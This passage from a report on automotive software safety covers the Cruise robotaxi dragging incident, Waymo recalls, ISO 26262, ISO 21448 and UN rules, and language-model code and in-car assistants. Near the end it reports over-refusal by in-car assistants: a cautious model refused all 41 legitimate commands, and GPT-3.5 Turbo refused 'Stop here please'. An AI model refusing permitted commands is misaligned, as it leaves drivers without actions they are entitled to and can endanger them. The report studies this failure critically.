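An agent that only writes code has the least direct power over a car. If it made a mistake like the one in the Jeep update, whether the mistake reached drivers would depend on the tests. Carmakers have their own standard for rating hazards such as lost drive power, but a team might never apply it to an update it regards as infotainment. An agent told to test such an update might check the screens, maps and phone app, and correctly report that they all work. To find this fault, it would probably have needed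 a test bench with the hybrid processor attached, and a reason to send that processor incomplete messages while simulating a drive. The earlier recall gave FCA US such a reason, but an agent would know about the recall only if someone included it in the instructions or gave the agent access to the records.

Managing a release calls for more caution, because one command can affect thousands of cars. An agent could still help by reading complaints early on a Saturday morning, noticing that they all came from cars with the new version, and pausing the release before the staff woke up. It makes sense to let an agent pause a release on its own but to require a person's approval for the next wave. A needless pause usually delays the update by a few days, while another wave of a faulty update could put thousands more drivers at risk. The risk of returning cars to the old version is in between, because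 this also installs software, and the old version may contain a fault that the new one repaired.

An in-car assistant acts on a single car but has no test stage between its command and the road. If it can only choose music and set the cabin temperature, a misunderstood request will rarely hurt anyone. Switching between electric and hybrid driving is more serious because the command goes to the system that moves the car. Remote start can be dangerous even in a parked car, because if it starts a hybrid's gasoline engine in a closed garage, the exhaust can poison people in the house. To prevent this, the assistant would need to check where the car is, or the car would have to block the command.

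Restricting the assistant's commands doesn't remove the risk from updates to its software. The Jeep's telematics module had no role in driving, yet an update to it cut drive power. If an assistant runs on a computer that exchanges messages with the drive system, its developers need to test what happens with each new version when those messages arrive late, incomplete or not at all.

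## The Cruise robotaxi collision of October 2023: a default safe action that injured a pedestrian

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had just knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over because its software was following a rule meant to make crashes less dangerous. The woman was still underneath, and the taxi dragged her about 20 feet (6 meters). She survived with severe injuries. Unlike the Jeep update, which cut drive power that drivers needed, the taxi's software did harm by moving the vehicle.

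The car belonged to Cruise, a company that General Motors (GM) controlled. AI controlled this car, unlike the equipment at Bellingham and Taum Sauk or the Jeeps. Cruise's software detected the objects around the car, predicted their movements with a deep learning model, and steered and braked without anyone approving its decisions.

In January 2024 Cruise gave California's utility regulator two investigations it had commissioned (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told officials, and the engineering firm Exponent examined what the car had done. Exponent relied on Cruise's data, and long passages of its analysis are blacked out. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out in a published comment that Exponent is known for working with defendants (Stanford CIS, 2024). Exponent's times and speeds come from the car's recordings and are probably sound,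 but its opinions on what the car could have avoided deserve more caution.

### Nine seconds on Fifth Street

At about 9:29 p.m. the taxi was waiting at a red light at Market Street, with a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left. Both cars set off when the light turned green. A woman was crossing on the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the taxi's lane and paused in front of the Nissan.

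| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Taxi's speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | 17.6 mph (28 km/h) | The Nissan hits the woman at about 21.7 mph (35 km/h) without braking |
| −1.2 | 17.9 mph | She comes off the Nissan |
| −0.8 | 18.4 mph | She lands face down in the taxi's lane |
| −0.25 | 19.1 mph (31 km/h) | The taxi begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 | 18.6 mph (30 km/h) | The taxi's front bumper hits her |
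| +0.2 | Falling | The left front wheel runs over her |
| +1.8 | 0 | The taxi stops for less than a tenth of a second, then begins to pull over |
| +3.8 | Up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) during the pullover | The traction control reacts because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| +5.8 | | The software detects a mismatch in wheel rotation and orders an immediate stop |
| +8.8 | 0 | The taxi comes to its final stop |

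The Nissan's driver fled. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), the safety engineer Philip Koopman notes that the taxi ended up with a rear wheel on the woman's legs.

Cruise had remote assistance staff in Arizona, but they could not have intervened between the first stop and the pullover, which were less than a tenth of a second apart. Even someone already watching the video had only seven seconds to understand the situation and halt the car.

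### Whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her

Exponent concluded that the taxi might have been unable to avoid the woman even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. Koopman disagrees and writes that the taxi had several possible ways to avoid the first impact.

Exponent's own figures support Koopman. The firm calculated that the taxi could have stopped in time if its software had called for full braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, when the car was 21.5 feet (6.6 meters) away. The Nissan had hit the woman more than two seconds before that point, when the taxi was about 75 feet (23 meters) away. The taxi sped up slightly over the next two and a half seconds.

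A human driver would probably have hit the woman too. Exponent estimates that drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and braking would have taken another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds, for a total longer than the 2.9 seconds available. Software can react much faster, but only to hazards it is programmed to check for. The taxi had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them. It checked each path for conflicts with its own route and found none, but it did not account for what would happen if the two collided.

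### How a frontal impact became a side impact

After a crash, Cruise's software decided whether the car should stay put or pull over. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), which Cruise wrote, explains that the decision depended on who or what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed.

The software located the impact by looking up where it had been tracking the object just before contact. It relied on lidar for tracking, which measures distances with laser pulses. The woman was lying so low and so close to the car that the relevant lidars could detect only one raised leg, bent outward toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision. It treated that as less severe than a frontal collision, so it pulled the car over instead of making an emergency stop.

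The software's error at this stage was about the pedestrian's position. It had also stopped recognizing her as a person about 0.3 seconds before the impact, but that made no difference because its crash rules treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a vulnerable person.

Without a second error, the car might not have dragged the pedestrian. The pullover rule required the car to stop in the outermost lane, and it was already there, next to a bike lane. But Cruise's map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot and the car kept driving to find a better one.

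The car had other evidence that something was underneath it. The left front wheel ran over the woman and set off the anti-lock brakes a quarter of a second after the impact. A left-side camera showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The traction control then reacted to the drag of her body, and the car kept going.

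The car stopped dragging the pedestrian because of a rule meant for vehicle malfunctions. The left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and the software treated this as a sign of a malfunction. Cruise had defined graded responses to possible malfunctions, and this one required an immediate stop.

According to Exponent, an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. The firm found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident. Apart from the map label, the system seems to have worked as its designers intended, in a situation they had not planned for. The road vehicle industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise without a malfunction.

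### No single safe state for a moving car

The tank and the heated vessel in the earlier examples each had a simple safe state, reached by closing the valve or cutting the heat. Developers of self-driving cars use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stopped position a car should reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Koopman attributes the dragging to the car's attempt to reach this condition without having detected the woman underneath it.

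Where a car should stop depends on its surroundings, as these illustrative cases show.

| Situation after an impact | If the car stays put | If the car pulls over |
|---|---|---|
| A person is under the car | Rescuers can reach the person | The car drags the person |
| Another car has scraped it on a freeway | Traffic may run into it at full speed | The passengers get out of the traffic |
| It has stopped on a railroad crossing | A train may hit it | It clears the tracks |
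| The impact has damaged the steering | It blocks a lane | It may hit someone else |

Neither column is safe in every row, so the safety of a fallback depends on how accurately the software identifies the physical situation. Cruise's graded responses to malfunctions have the same weakness. The car was to pull over for moderate faults and stop quickly in its lane for the worst ones. These rules took account of how well the car could still drive, but that doesn't help if the software is wrong about what is under the wheels.

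The software also has to be sure enough of its belief, and how sure depends on what a mistake would cost. Call the probability that someone is under the car *p*, the harm from dragging that person *D*, and the expected harm from blocking the lane *S*. If moving is harmless when nobody is there, the car should move only when:

*p* × *D* < *S*, or *p* < *S* ÷ *D*

Suppose that dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a city lane for a few minutes. The car should stay put unless it is at least 99.9 percent sure that nobody is underneath. A track based on a glimpse of one leg can't support that confidence, even if such tracks are usually right. On a dark freeway, blocking a lane might be 100 times as dangerous as in the city, and the car could reasonably move with 90 percent confidence. These numbers are invented, but they show why a car should not simply act on its best guess about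 the side of the impact.

A car that stays put for half a minute can also still pull over afterward, but the harm from dragging someone cannot be undone. Koopman suggests that a robotaxi that has hit a pedestrian should wait for remote confirmation before it moves. That seems clearly right on a street with a 25 mph limit, as here. Remote staff would need to answer quickly and see the space around the wheels, and on a freeway the wait itself could be deadly.

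### The recall

Cruise paused its driverless fleet on October 26 and filed the recall, which covered 950 copies of the driving software, on November 7. By then the company had spent about three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations to find out when the error could happen again. It concluded that the circumstances were rare and typically involved a pedestrian low to the ground in the car's path.

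Cruise updated the part of the software that detects collisions and chooses the response. It stated that a car with the update would have remained stationary on October 2, but the filing does not explain how the new version determines whether to pull over. If the update only improves how the software locates low objects, the car would still pull over after other impacts that it misjudged.

The filing also says the taxi "braked aggressively" before it hit the woman. Exponent measured a drop in speed of only half a mile per hour before the impact, with nearly all of the slowing coming afterward.

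### What Cruise left out

Koopman writes that the remote assistance contractors seemed to know about the dragging almost at once. Cruise's crisis team found out only at 3:45 the next morning, when an engineer who had looked at data from the remote assistance center posted a message. Until then, the managers had concentrated on correcting news reports that blamed the taxi and left out the Nissan.

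More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials on October 3. Cruise did not mention it in its meetings with the San Francisco mayor's office, NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). According to Quinn Emanuel, the staff meant to play a 45-second video and let officials ask questions, but internet problems probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing it clearly. NHTSA received a copy within hours. The city's police, fire and transport departments saw the whole video and discussed the dragging. Journalists saw only a shorter clip that ended before the taxi hit the woman, and Cruise did not correct the story later.

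Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and found no proof that anyone had intended to deceive regulators. But the firm worked for Cruise and GM, did not interview the regulators, and could not establish which video Cruise had shown the DMV.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. In its own account, Cruise acknowledged that one stated reason was its failure to disclose the dragging. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and Cruise laid off 24 percent of its staff.

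In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay fines of $1.5 million to NHTSA over incomplete crash reports and $112,500 to California's utility regulator. It paid a further $500,000 in a federal criminal case, in which it admitted filing a false report to influence an investigation. That admission is hard to reconcile with the explanation that Cruise had good intentions and a poor internet connection. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi service, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition.

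Cruise's silence could have put others at risk after the woman was already injured, because its driverless cars kept running with the same rule for more than three weeks. A regulator that knew about the pullover on October 3 could have asked at once whether Cruise's other cars would do the same.

### Two later recalls at Waymo

Cruise's software had the wrong position for the person it hit. Software can also detect a hazard and still respond wrongly. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has had two recalls for this kind of failure.

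The first recall covered 3,067 vehicles. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. Waymo's software stopped or slowed down for such buses, but it also had a rule against getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the software could treat a waiting car as blocking the bus and make it drive on to get out of the way.

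Both rules are sensible, and the second had been in the software for some time without causing this behavior. The trouble began with an August 20, 2025 release that changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Developers who tested only the new predictions could easily have missed the effect on an old rule. The police issued 12 citations between September 25 and November 14, and no car hit anyone. Waymo released a correction in stages from November 5 to 17.

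The update may not have been enough. The NTSB is investigating an incident in Austin on January 12, 2026, and similar incidents involving the same school district. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

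The second recall covered 3,791 vehicles. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit detected flood water that it might be unable to cross, slowed down, and drove in. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), lists loss of control as the danger. Slowing down is a good response to most uncertain hazards on a road, including ordinary puddles, but a car should stop for water that is too deep to cross. On the day of the incident, Waymo began restricting where and when its cars could drive in weather that might flood fast roads. This interim measure keeps the cars away from flood water but doesn't change how they respond to it. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May.

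### Crash rates

These failures should be weighed against the harm human drivers cause. In San Francisco, the Nissan's human driver caused the first collision and fled. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that its cars' rate of serious crashes is 95 percent below that of human drivers. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives earlier company figures of 80 percent fewer crashes with injuries, 91 percent fewer with serious injuries and 92 percent fewer involving pedestrians.

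Waymo produced these figures about its own cars, and they depend on which human drivers and roads it chose for comparison. But the differences are so large that even if Waymo had considerably overstated its advantage, replacing human drivers with its cars would probably prevent many more injuries than faulty rules like these have caused.

Cruise could have made a similar argument on October 1, 2023. The accident was the first in which one of its cars injured a pedestrian, after more than five million miles (eight million kilometers) of driving. But one event is very little evidence. If such injuries happen at random, one in five million miles is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate anywhere between one in 0.9 million miles and one in about 200 million, a range that could include both dangerous and excellent fleets.

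An average over past miles is also unlikely to reveal a fault that appears only in rare circumstances, or one introduced by a recent software release. Between October 1 and November 9, 2026, Waymo recorded 11 incidents in which its cars drove in closed freeway lanes. Nobody was hurt, so the incidents did not raise the injury count. California's DMV still barred the cars from the state's freeways that month because they kept entering zones where people were working on the road.

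## The road vehicle standards: from hazard rating to software update

The Jeep update caused a computer to malfunction, and Cruise's software injured a woman largely because it worked as designed. In the car industry, ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software, and a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing has failed. Newer documents deal with AI components, driverless cars and software updates.

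ISO 26262 derives from IEC 61508, and its current edition dates from December 2018. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) gives its method for rating hazards.

### Rating one hazard

Engineers rate a hazard, such as a car suddenly losing all drive power on a motorway, before they design any protection against it. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* describes the three scales they use. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries), exposure from E0 ("incredible") to E4 (high probability), and controllability from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

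Exposure is an estimate of how much of its time a car spends in driving situations where a given fault would be dangerous. The engineers assume that the fault has happened, so how often it occurs does not affect the rating.

These ratings are illustrative. Severity is S3, because traffic may hit a slowing car at high speed. Exposure is E4, the class for situations that take up more than a tenth of driving time. Controllability is C2, which means that at least 90 but fewer than 99 percent of drivers could avoid harm, here by coasting to the hard shoulder.

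A grid, reproduced in Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?*, then determines the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). Adding the three class numbers gives the same result. A sum of 10 is ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Any lower sum is QM, for "quality management", which means the maker's ordinary development process is enough. A zero on any scale takes the event out of the standard.

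For the motorway, 3 + 4 + 2 = 9, so the hazard gets ASIL C. Each of the other rows changes one rating.

| Situation (illustrative) | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway with a hard shoulder | S3 | E4 | C2 | ASIL C |
| Dense traffic and no shoulder | S3 | E4 | C3 | ASIL D |
| Nearly all drivers can coast to safety | S3 | E4 | C1 | ASIL B |
| Traffic so slow that a collision causes light injuries | S1 | E4 | C2 | ASIL A |
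| A stretch of road that cars seldom use | S3 | E2 | C2 | ASIL A |

Development cost rises most between ASIL B and ASIL C, and for this hazard the choice between them depends on whether 98 or 99 percent of drivers would reach the shoulder. Nobody can measure that precisely, so a small disagreement can be expensive. SAE International's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023) gives makers example results for collision hazards, which at least makes an unusually lenient rating easier to spot.

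A subtler error is to underrate exposure by dividing driving into too many situations. Suppose a team splits motorway driving, which makes up 20 percent of a car's driving time, into 25 equal situations by weather, traffic and time of day. Each takes up 0.8 percent of driving time and falls into E2, so the rating drops by two levels although the car is no safer. The standard forbids describing situations in so much detail that the ASIL falls inappropriately, but someone has to notice that this has happened.

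Electronic Design points out that controllability means control by the driver, not by the car's electronics. A robotaxi has no driver, so most hazards that a driver could have handled would presumably move to C3, and the motorway hazard would become ASIL D.

### From the rating to the software

An ASIL reduces risk only when engineers act on it. A presentation by NHTSA shows how they get from a hazard to requirements for particular parts of the car. They write a safety goal, which carries the ASIL, and then decide how the car will detect the fault, what safe state it will enter and how it will warn the driver. The values here are invented.

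| Step | For loss of drive power |
|---|---|
| Safety goal (ASIL C) | A moving car keeps enough power to leave its traffic lane |
| Fault detection | The drive computer notices a missing or incomplete message within 100 milliseconds |
| Safe state | Reduced power for at least 60 seconds |
| Driver warning | A message appears as soon as power falls |
| Software requirement | Discard an incomplete message from the cellular module and keep driving without it |

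The last row is a single condition that a competent programmer could code in minutes. Realizing that the car needs it is harder, because the team must start from the hazard and work back through every computer that could cause it, including those that have nothing to do with driving.

The cellular module may have no safety requirements and be rated QM. ISO 26262 allows such a component to share a car, or even a processor, with ASIL C software only if the maker shows freedom from interference, meaning that a failure in one cannot cause a dangerous failure in the other. Otherwise the maker must develop both to ASIL C. For software, the standard covers interference through timing, memory and communication.

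| Kind of interference | How a QM function could disturb the drive software | Typical protection |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A map search uses up the processor's time | A fixed time budget for each task |
| Memory | A faulty routine overwrites a stored speed | Hardware that blocks writes outside a program's own area |
| Communication | An incomplete message leaves the drive software waiting | Checksums, and a time limit followed by a fallback value |

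These protections have to be on the receiving side and meet the stricter level. A maker can then update the maps every month without repeating the ASIL C work on the drive software, as long as the protections cover whatever the new version might do.

Makers may also split a requirement between independent components, which is called ASIL decomposition. For example, two ASIL A components can together meet an ASIL B requirement if no single cause can disable both. The standard also allows one component to meet the full requirement while the other stays at QM, so an AI component can stay at QM while a simple, conventional checker meets the full requirement.

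### Hazards without a fault

Even with every part in working order, a car's emergency braking system can mistake an overhead motorway sign for a stopped truck and brake sharply, as it should for a real truck. ISO 26262 does little to prevent this. In *ISO 26262第三版值得期待的新内容* (2024), a Chinese-language post, the testing company UL Solutions explains that the standard limits only faulty behavior and does not address situational awareness or the intended function.

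ISO 21448 (2022), "Safety of the intended functionality", fills this gap. Engineers look for insufficiencies, such as a radar that cannot judge height well, and for the conditions that trigger them, such as a sign just beyond the crest of a hill. They also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver reading a book because the car seems to steer well by itself. They may then fit a better sensor, restrict the function to fewer roads, or make a warning clearer.

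The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the maker knows about them. Makers address known hazardous scenarios through ordinary engineering. Unknown ones are harder, and makers search for them through simulation, track tests and long drives on public roads. For Cruise, a pedestrian lying partly under a car was probably an unknown hazardous scenario until October 2023.

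No amount of driving can prove that the group is empty, so ISO 21448 has makers set a target for the remaining risk and show that they have met it.

### AI components and the safety case

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI components inside vehicles. A maker derives safety requirements for the AI component from those for the car, then specifies what the training and test data must contain. For a pedestrian detector, that could include images of people lying on the road. The maker must test the trained component, argue that the remaining errors are acceptable, and watch for new errors once the cars are in use.

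This is demanding but feasible for a detector that the maker trains itself. It is much harder for a general-purpose language model that an AI company trained on web text. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, a study from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026), points out that the carmaker had no control over such a model's data or training and has little access to its technical details. The specification also requires value alignment, which it defines as behavior "aligned with human values and with the expected human intent of the system". It suggests methods such as adversarial testing and reward modelling, but devotes only a few short sections to the subject.

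UL 4600, an American standard whose principal author was Philip Koopman, takes a broader approach and covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. The maker writes a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe in a particular setting, and an independent assessor checks it. The standard does not prescribe a design or set a pass mark.

A safety case breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each. The top claim might be that a robotaxi is acceptably safe on the streets of one city. A narrower claim could be that the car never moves after a collision while someone may be underneath. To support that, the maker would need evidence that the car's sensors can detect what is under the bumper, that the software keeps the car stopped when they can't, and that an error in the map doesn't override this. The assessor looks for gaps in the case.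 UL 4600 also calls for measurements in service that would show when an assumption is no longer true.

A well-written safety case can still omit a danger that its writers never considered. UL 4600 counters this with long lists of topics that every case must address. These lists help most with dangers that someone has already encountered elsewhere.

Feakins and colleagues tried to build such an argument for a language model that helps steer a car. They divided one hazard, delayed steering, into delays from slow computation and delays from a misaligned model. They could not establish either branch because they lacked adequate evidence for several of the lowest-level claims. The result is useful because the format shows exactly which evidence is missing.

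### What a maker must check before an update

UN Regulation 156 governs vehicle software updates in the countries that apply it, including those of the European Union. The EU has required all new cars to comply since July 2024. A maker first needs a software update management system, which is a set of company procedures that an authority audits and certifies for at most three years. For each update, the maker must then assess and record the points below. The right-hand column shows how they apply to an example update of a cellular module.

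| Point to assess and record | For the cellular module |
|---|---|
| Which cars will receive the update, and whether it suits their hardware and software | A list of models and versions |
| Which other systems interact with the updated one | The drive computer exchanges messages with it |
| Whether it affects a system that the authority has approved | Possibly not |
| Whether it affects anything the car needs for safe, continued operation | Yes, through the drive computer |
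| Whether it adds or changes functions | A new map feature |
| How the maker tested it and how it installs safely | Tests with a drive computer attached |

The second row matters most for a fault like Jeep's, because writing down the link to the drive computer gives a team a reason to test it. A team that overlooks the link can complete every row and still release a dangerous update. The authority audits the procedures and doesn't test each release, but the maker must go back to it before releasing an update that affects an approved system.

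For an over-the-air update, the car must also have enough battery charge to finish the installation, and the owner must be told what the update is for. If the installation fails or is interrupted, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. This last rule would not catch software that installs correctly but then works incorrectly on the road.

ISO 24089 (2023) is a voluntary standard for organizing vehicle software updates. It covers the company, the project, the servers that distribute updates, the vehicle, the software package and the campaign that delivers it. ISO 26262 also applies to changes. The draft of the next edition of ISO 26262 addresses changes to systems that manufacturers have already released, according to ISS, Serbia's standards institute.

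These rules are designed for software that is sent to the car, but the supplier of an assistant's language model can replace the model in a data center without sending anything to the vehicle. Regulation 156 defines an update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, so it is doubtful whether such a replacement counts. A cautious carmaker would treat it as an update anyway.

### Approval before sale and recall after it

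In Europe, an authority approves each type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, without advance approval from NHTSA. Those standards cover areas like braking and crash protection, but none requires makers to follow ISO 26262 or to assess updates as they must under Regulation 156.

NHTSA's main power is to investigate complaints and order recalls once vehicles are on the road, though makers start most recalls themselves. A maker that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must report it within five working days. FCA US met that deadline after the Jeep update, but the faulty software had reached the cars a week before it filed the report.

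The regulator, NHTSA, knows the ISO method well. It published *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System* (Becker, 2020), which followed the early steps of ISO 26262 to examine faulty accelerator signals in electric vehicles. American vehicle makers can do the same voluntarily, and one that didn't might struggle to defend itself in court after a crash.

The American system makes it easy for makers to send out a correction quickly, and the threat of a recall gives them a strong reason to be careful. But it does not require them to write down, before release, what an update could disturb. The European system seems better suited to software, because one release can reach a whole fleet before the first complaint. Its advantage is modest as long as makers judge for themselves which updates matter.

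### The UN rules on automated driving

On June 24, 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The forum held two votes on identical rules, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. In one vote, more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part and approved the rules unanimously. Under that agreement, a country accepts vehicles approved in another without further checks. In the other, 13 countries, including the United States, Canada and China, added the rules to a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition of approvals.

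UN Regulation 185, the version under the 1958 agreement, relies more on a safety management system, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). An automated car must drive at least as well as a competent human and store safety-related data, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules don't cover systems that only assist a driver.

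In early December 2026 the regulation was not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect about a month after the vote, but an official of the responsible UN group told AFP that it would take effect in January 2027. The later date fits the procedure described by the European Commission (2025), under which a new UN regulation takes effect unless enough countries object within six months of notification. A follow-up group was due to meet in The Hague from December 7 to 11, and the agenda listed by GlobalAutoRegs included safety cases and in-service monitoring.

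The American vote does not by itself change anything on American roads. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that each country has to put the 1998 version into effect through its own regulatory process. Until NHTSA puts it into effect, a robotaxi company in the United States has no federal duty to submit a safety case.

### The next edition of ISO 26262

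The third edition of ISO 26262 was still in preparation in late 2026. DIN's *Road vehicles* project page lists Part 2, on safety management, as a draft international standard. Another DIN page lists Part 6, on software, at the earlier working draft stage, though that entry may be out of date. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), UL Solutions did not expect publication before 2027.

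The Chinese-language post, which gives more detail on AI, predicts that the software part will become more suitable for machine learning, add guidance on handling training data, and match ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083. According to BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems*, ISO/TS 5083 offers guidance on demonstrating the safety of automated vehicles. The post also discusses cars that must keep working after a fault, as a driver on a motorway needs. For now, makers have to work with the 2018 text.

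### Code written by a language model

ISO 26262 doesn't prohibit code written by a language model. It requires evidence for the code, such as reviews, tests and links from each function to the requirement behind it, which an engineer can check whoever wrote the code. *Generating Automotive Code* (Kirchner and Knoll, 2025) argues for having a model write code against tests and using static analysis (automatic inspection of code without running it) and formal verification to check the result.

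The standard's rules for development tools also apply to the model. A tool that can introduce an error needs no qualification if later steps are very likely to catch the error. A maker could therefore use a model that nobody understands, as long as the later checks are good enough. The dispute is about how many of the model's errors those checks catch.

Early results on the code itself were poor. Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, checked generated code against MISRA C++, a set of rules for avoiding error-prone features of the language. Every model's code broke some of the rules, from 13 violations for DeepSeek to 67 for Meta AI. These results are a weak objection to using generated code today, because analysis programs can find such violations automatically, models can often correct them, and models have improved a great deal since.

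The supplier AUMOVIO tried a coding assistant on its production software. In *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) compared generated functions with ones that AUMOVIO's engineers had written, using simple pattern checkers based on automotive coding rules. In C, the best model's functions averaged 1.22 violations each, compared with 2.45 for the engineers' functions.

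The models' code was probably no safer than the engineers'. The models added defensive checks everywhere, such as testing whether a piece of data exists before using it, and this improved their results with the checkers. The engineers often left out such a test because another part of the program already guaranteed the result, but a checker that reads one function at a time cannot detect that. The extra tests also take up memory and complicate the timing analysis. For C++, where the rules depended more on the company's own conventions, the engineers did better on coding patterns, with 0.84 violations against 1.25 for the best model.

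So a maker can't use a good score from such a checker as proof that it would catch the model's errors. Zinovyeva and colleagues didn't measure whether the generated code compiled, passed tests or met its requirements. They also warn that a generator and a checker from the same model family may miss the same defect. Their assistant lets developers run the checks themselves instead of relying on the model to do it. In a two-week trial with nine developers, only one reported that the generated code always followed the rules.

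Formal verification offers stronger evidence, because a proof that code meets its requirement holds regardless of who or what wrote the code. But it can't reveal a missing requirement, such as one to discard incomplete messages from the cellular module. Code from a language model can probably meet ISO 26262 if people derive the requirements from the hazards and independent tools check the result. If one model wrote the requirements, the code and the tests, there would be little reason to trust any of them.

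### Assistants that operate vehicle functions

The argument for generated code doesn't apply to an assistant, because the assistant's output goes to the car without a review. Even an assistant that can only answer questions may do harm. In *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (2026), which BMW supported, testers tried to find cases where a car-manual assistant failed to pass on safety information. An assistant that can unlock doors or switch off lane keeping also has to judge whether a request is safe at that moment.

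In *From Intent to Action* (2026), Afroze, Zhang and colleagues tested this judgment in 202 written scenarios. Each model had to choose among seven responses, including executing the command, refusing it, asking for confirmation and leaving the action to the driver. Executing the command immediately was wrong in 161 scenarios, but the three strongest models still did so in two or three of them.

That is an error rate of 1 to 2 percent. If 100,000 cars each received one such request a month, a model with two errors in 161 would wrongly execute about 1,200 commands a month. The real figure could be quite different, because the researchers chose the scenarios and the correct answers, and some errors would be harmless. Even so, this error rate is far too high for a function with an ASIL.

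Making a model more cautious doesn't solve the problem. With general safety advice in its instructions, the smallest model executed no commands that it shouldn't have, but it also refused all 41 that it should have carried out. Refusing a command can be dangerous in a moving car. When Feakins and colleagues spoke 30 driving commands to an open-source voice-control system, GPT-3.5 Turbo responded to "Stop here please" by apologizing that it could not assist.

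Speech recognition caused other errors. In one run it returned empty text for a request to slow down and move right, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose a lane change to the left. Responses were also too slow. The fastest model took an average of 1.8 seconds from speech to command, during which a car at 65 miles per hour (105 km/h) travels 53 meters. Gemini 3 Flash Preview once took 105 seconds, in which the same car would travel about 3 kilometers. The researchers used a laptop, and a small model inside the car could be much faster, but a manufacturer would have to guarantee a maximum delay as well as a good average.

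Afroze and colleagues conclude that a separate layer must check permissions and the state of the vehicle before any command takes effect. This matches the decomposition that ISO 26262 already allows, in which the assistant is rated QM and a conventional checker is assigned the whole ASIL. A rule that keeps the doors locked above walking speed is easy to specify and test, and it works regardless of how the model reaches its decision.

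*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic, 2026) describes a more ambitious checker. A language model translates the maker's written policy into rules, and ordinary code then applies them to each proposed action. One rule requires closing any window that is more than 20 percent open when the air conditioning goes on. The assistant with the checker completed 16 of 30 test tasks in all three attempts, compared with 15 for the baseline without it. Each turn took 19.2 seconds with the checker and 3.2 seconds for the baseline.

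This checker could not meet an ASIL as it stands. A language model translates policies into its rules, and if a translation is wrong, the code enforces the wrong rule. If one of its checks crashes, the system ignores that check and lets the action through. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a safety function should normally block the action. The checker also cannot detect when the assistant should have asked the driver a question.

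For windows, doors and seats, a maker can probably show compliance by putting fixed rules outside the model. Such rules are not enough for steering and braking, because a checker that blocks bad commands cannot supply a necessary command that the model fails to send. If the model fails to brake, a driver can still press the pedal, but a passenger in a car without pedals would depend on another system to brake.

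## Language models writing controller programs: the PLCWorld tests

Language models also write programs for the programmable logic controllers (PLCs) that run conveyors, pumps and grippers. An engineer can review and test such a program before it moves anything, but has little chance to do so when an agent operates a running plant. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected programs written by six models to simulated machines. The best model's programs completed most of the simpler tasks but only a quarter of the hard ones, and often broke safety rules on the hard tasks.

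### A hundred passes a second

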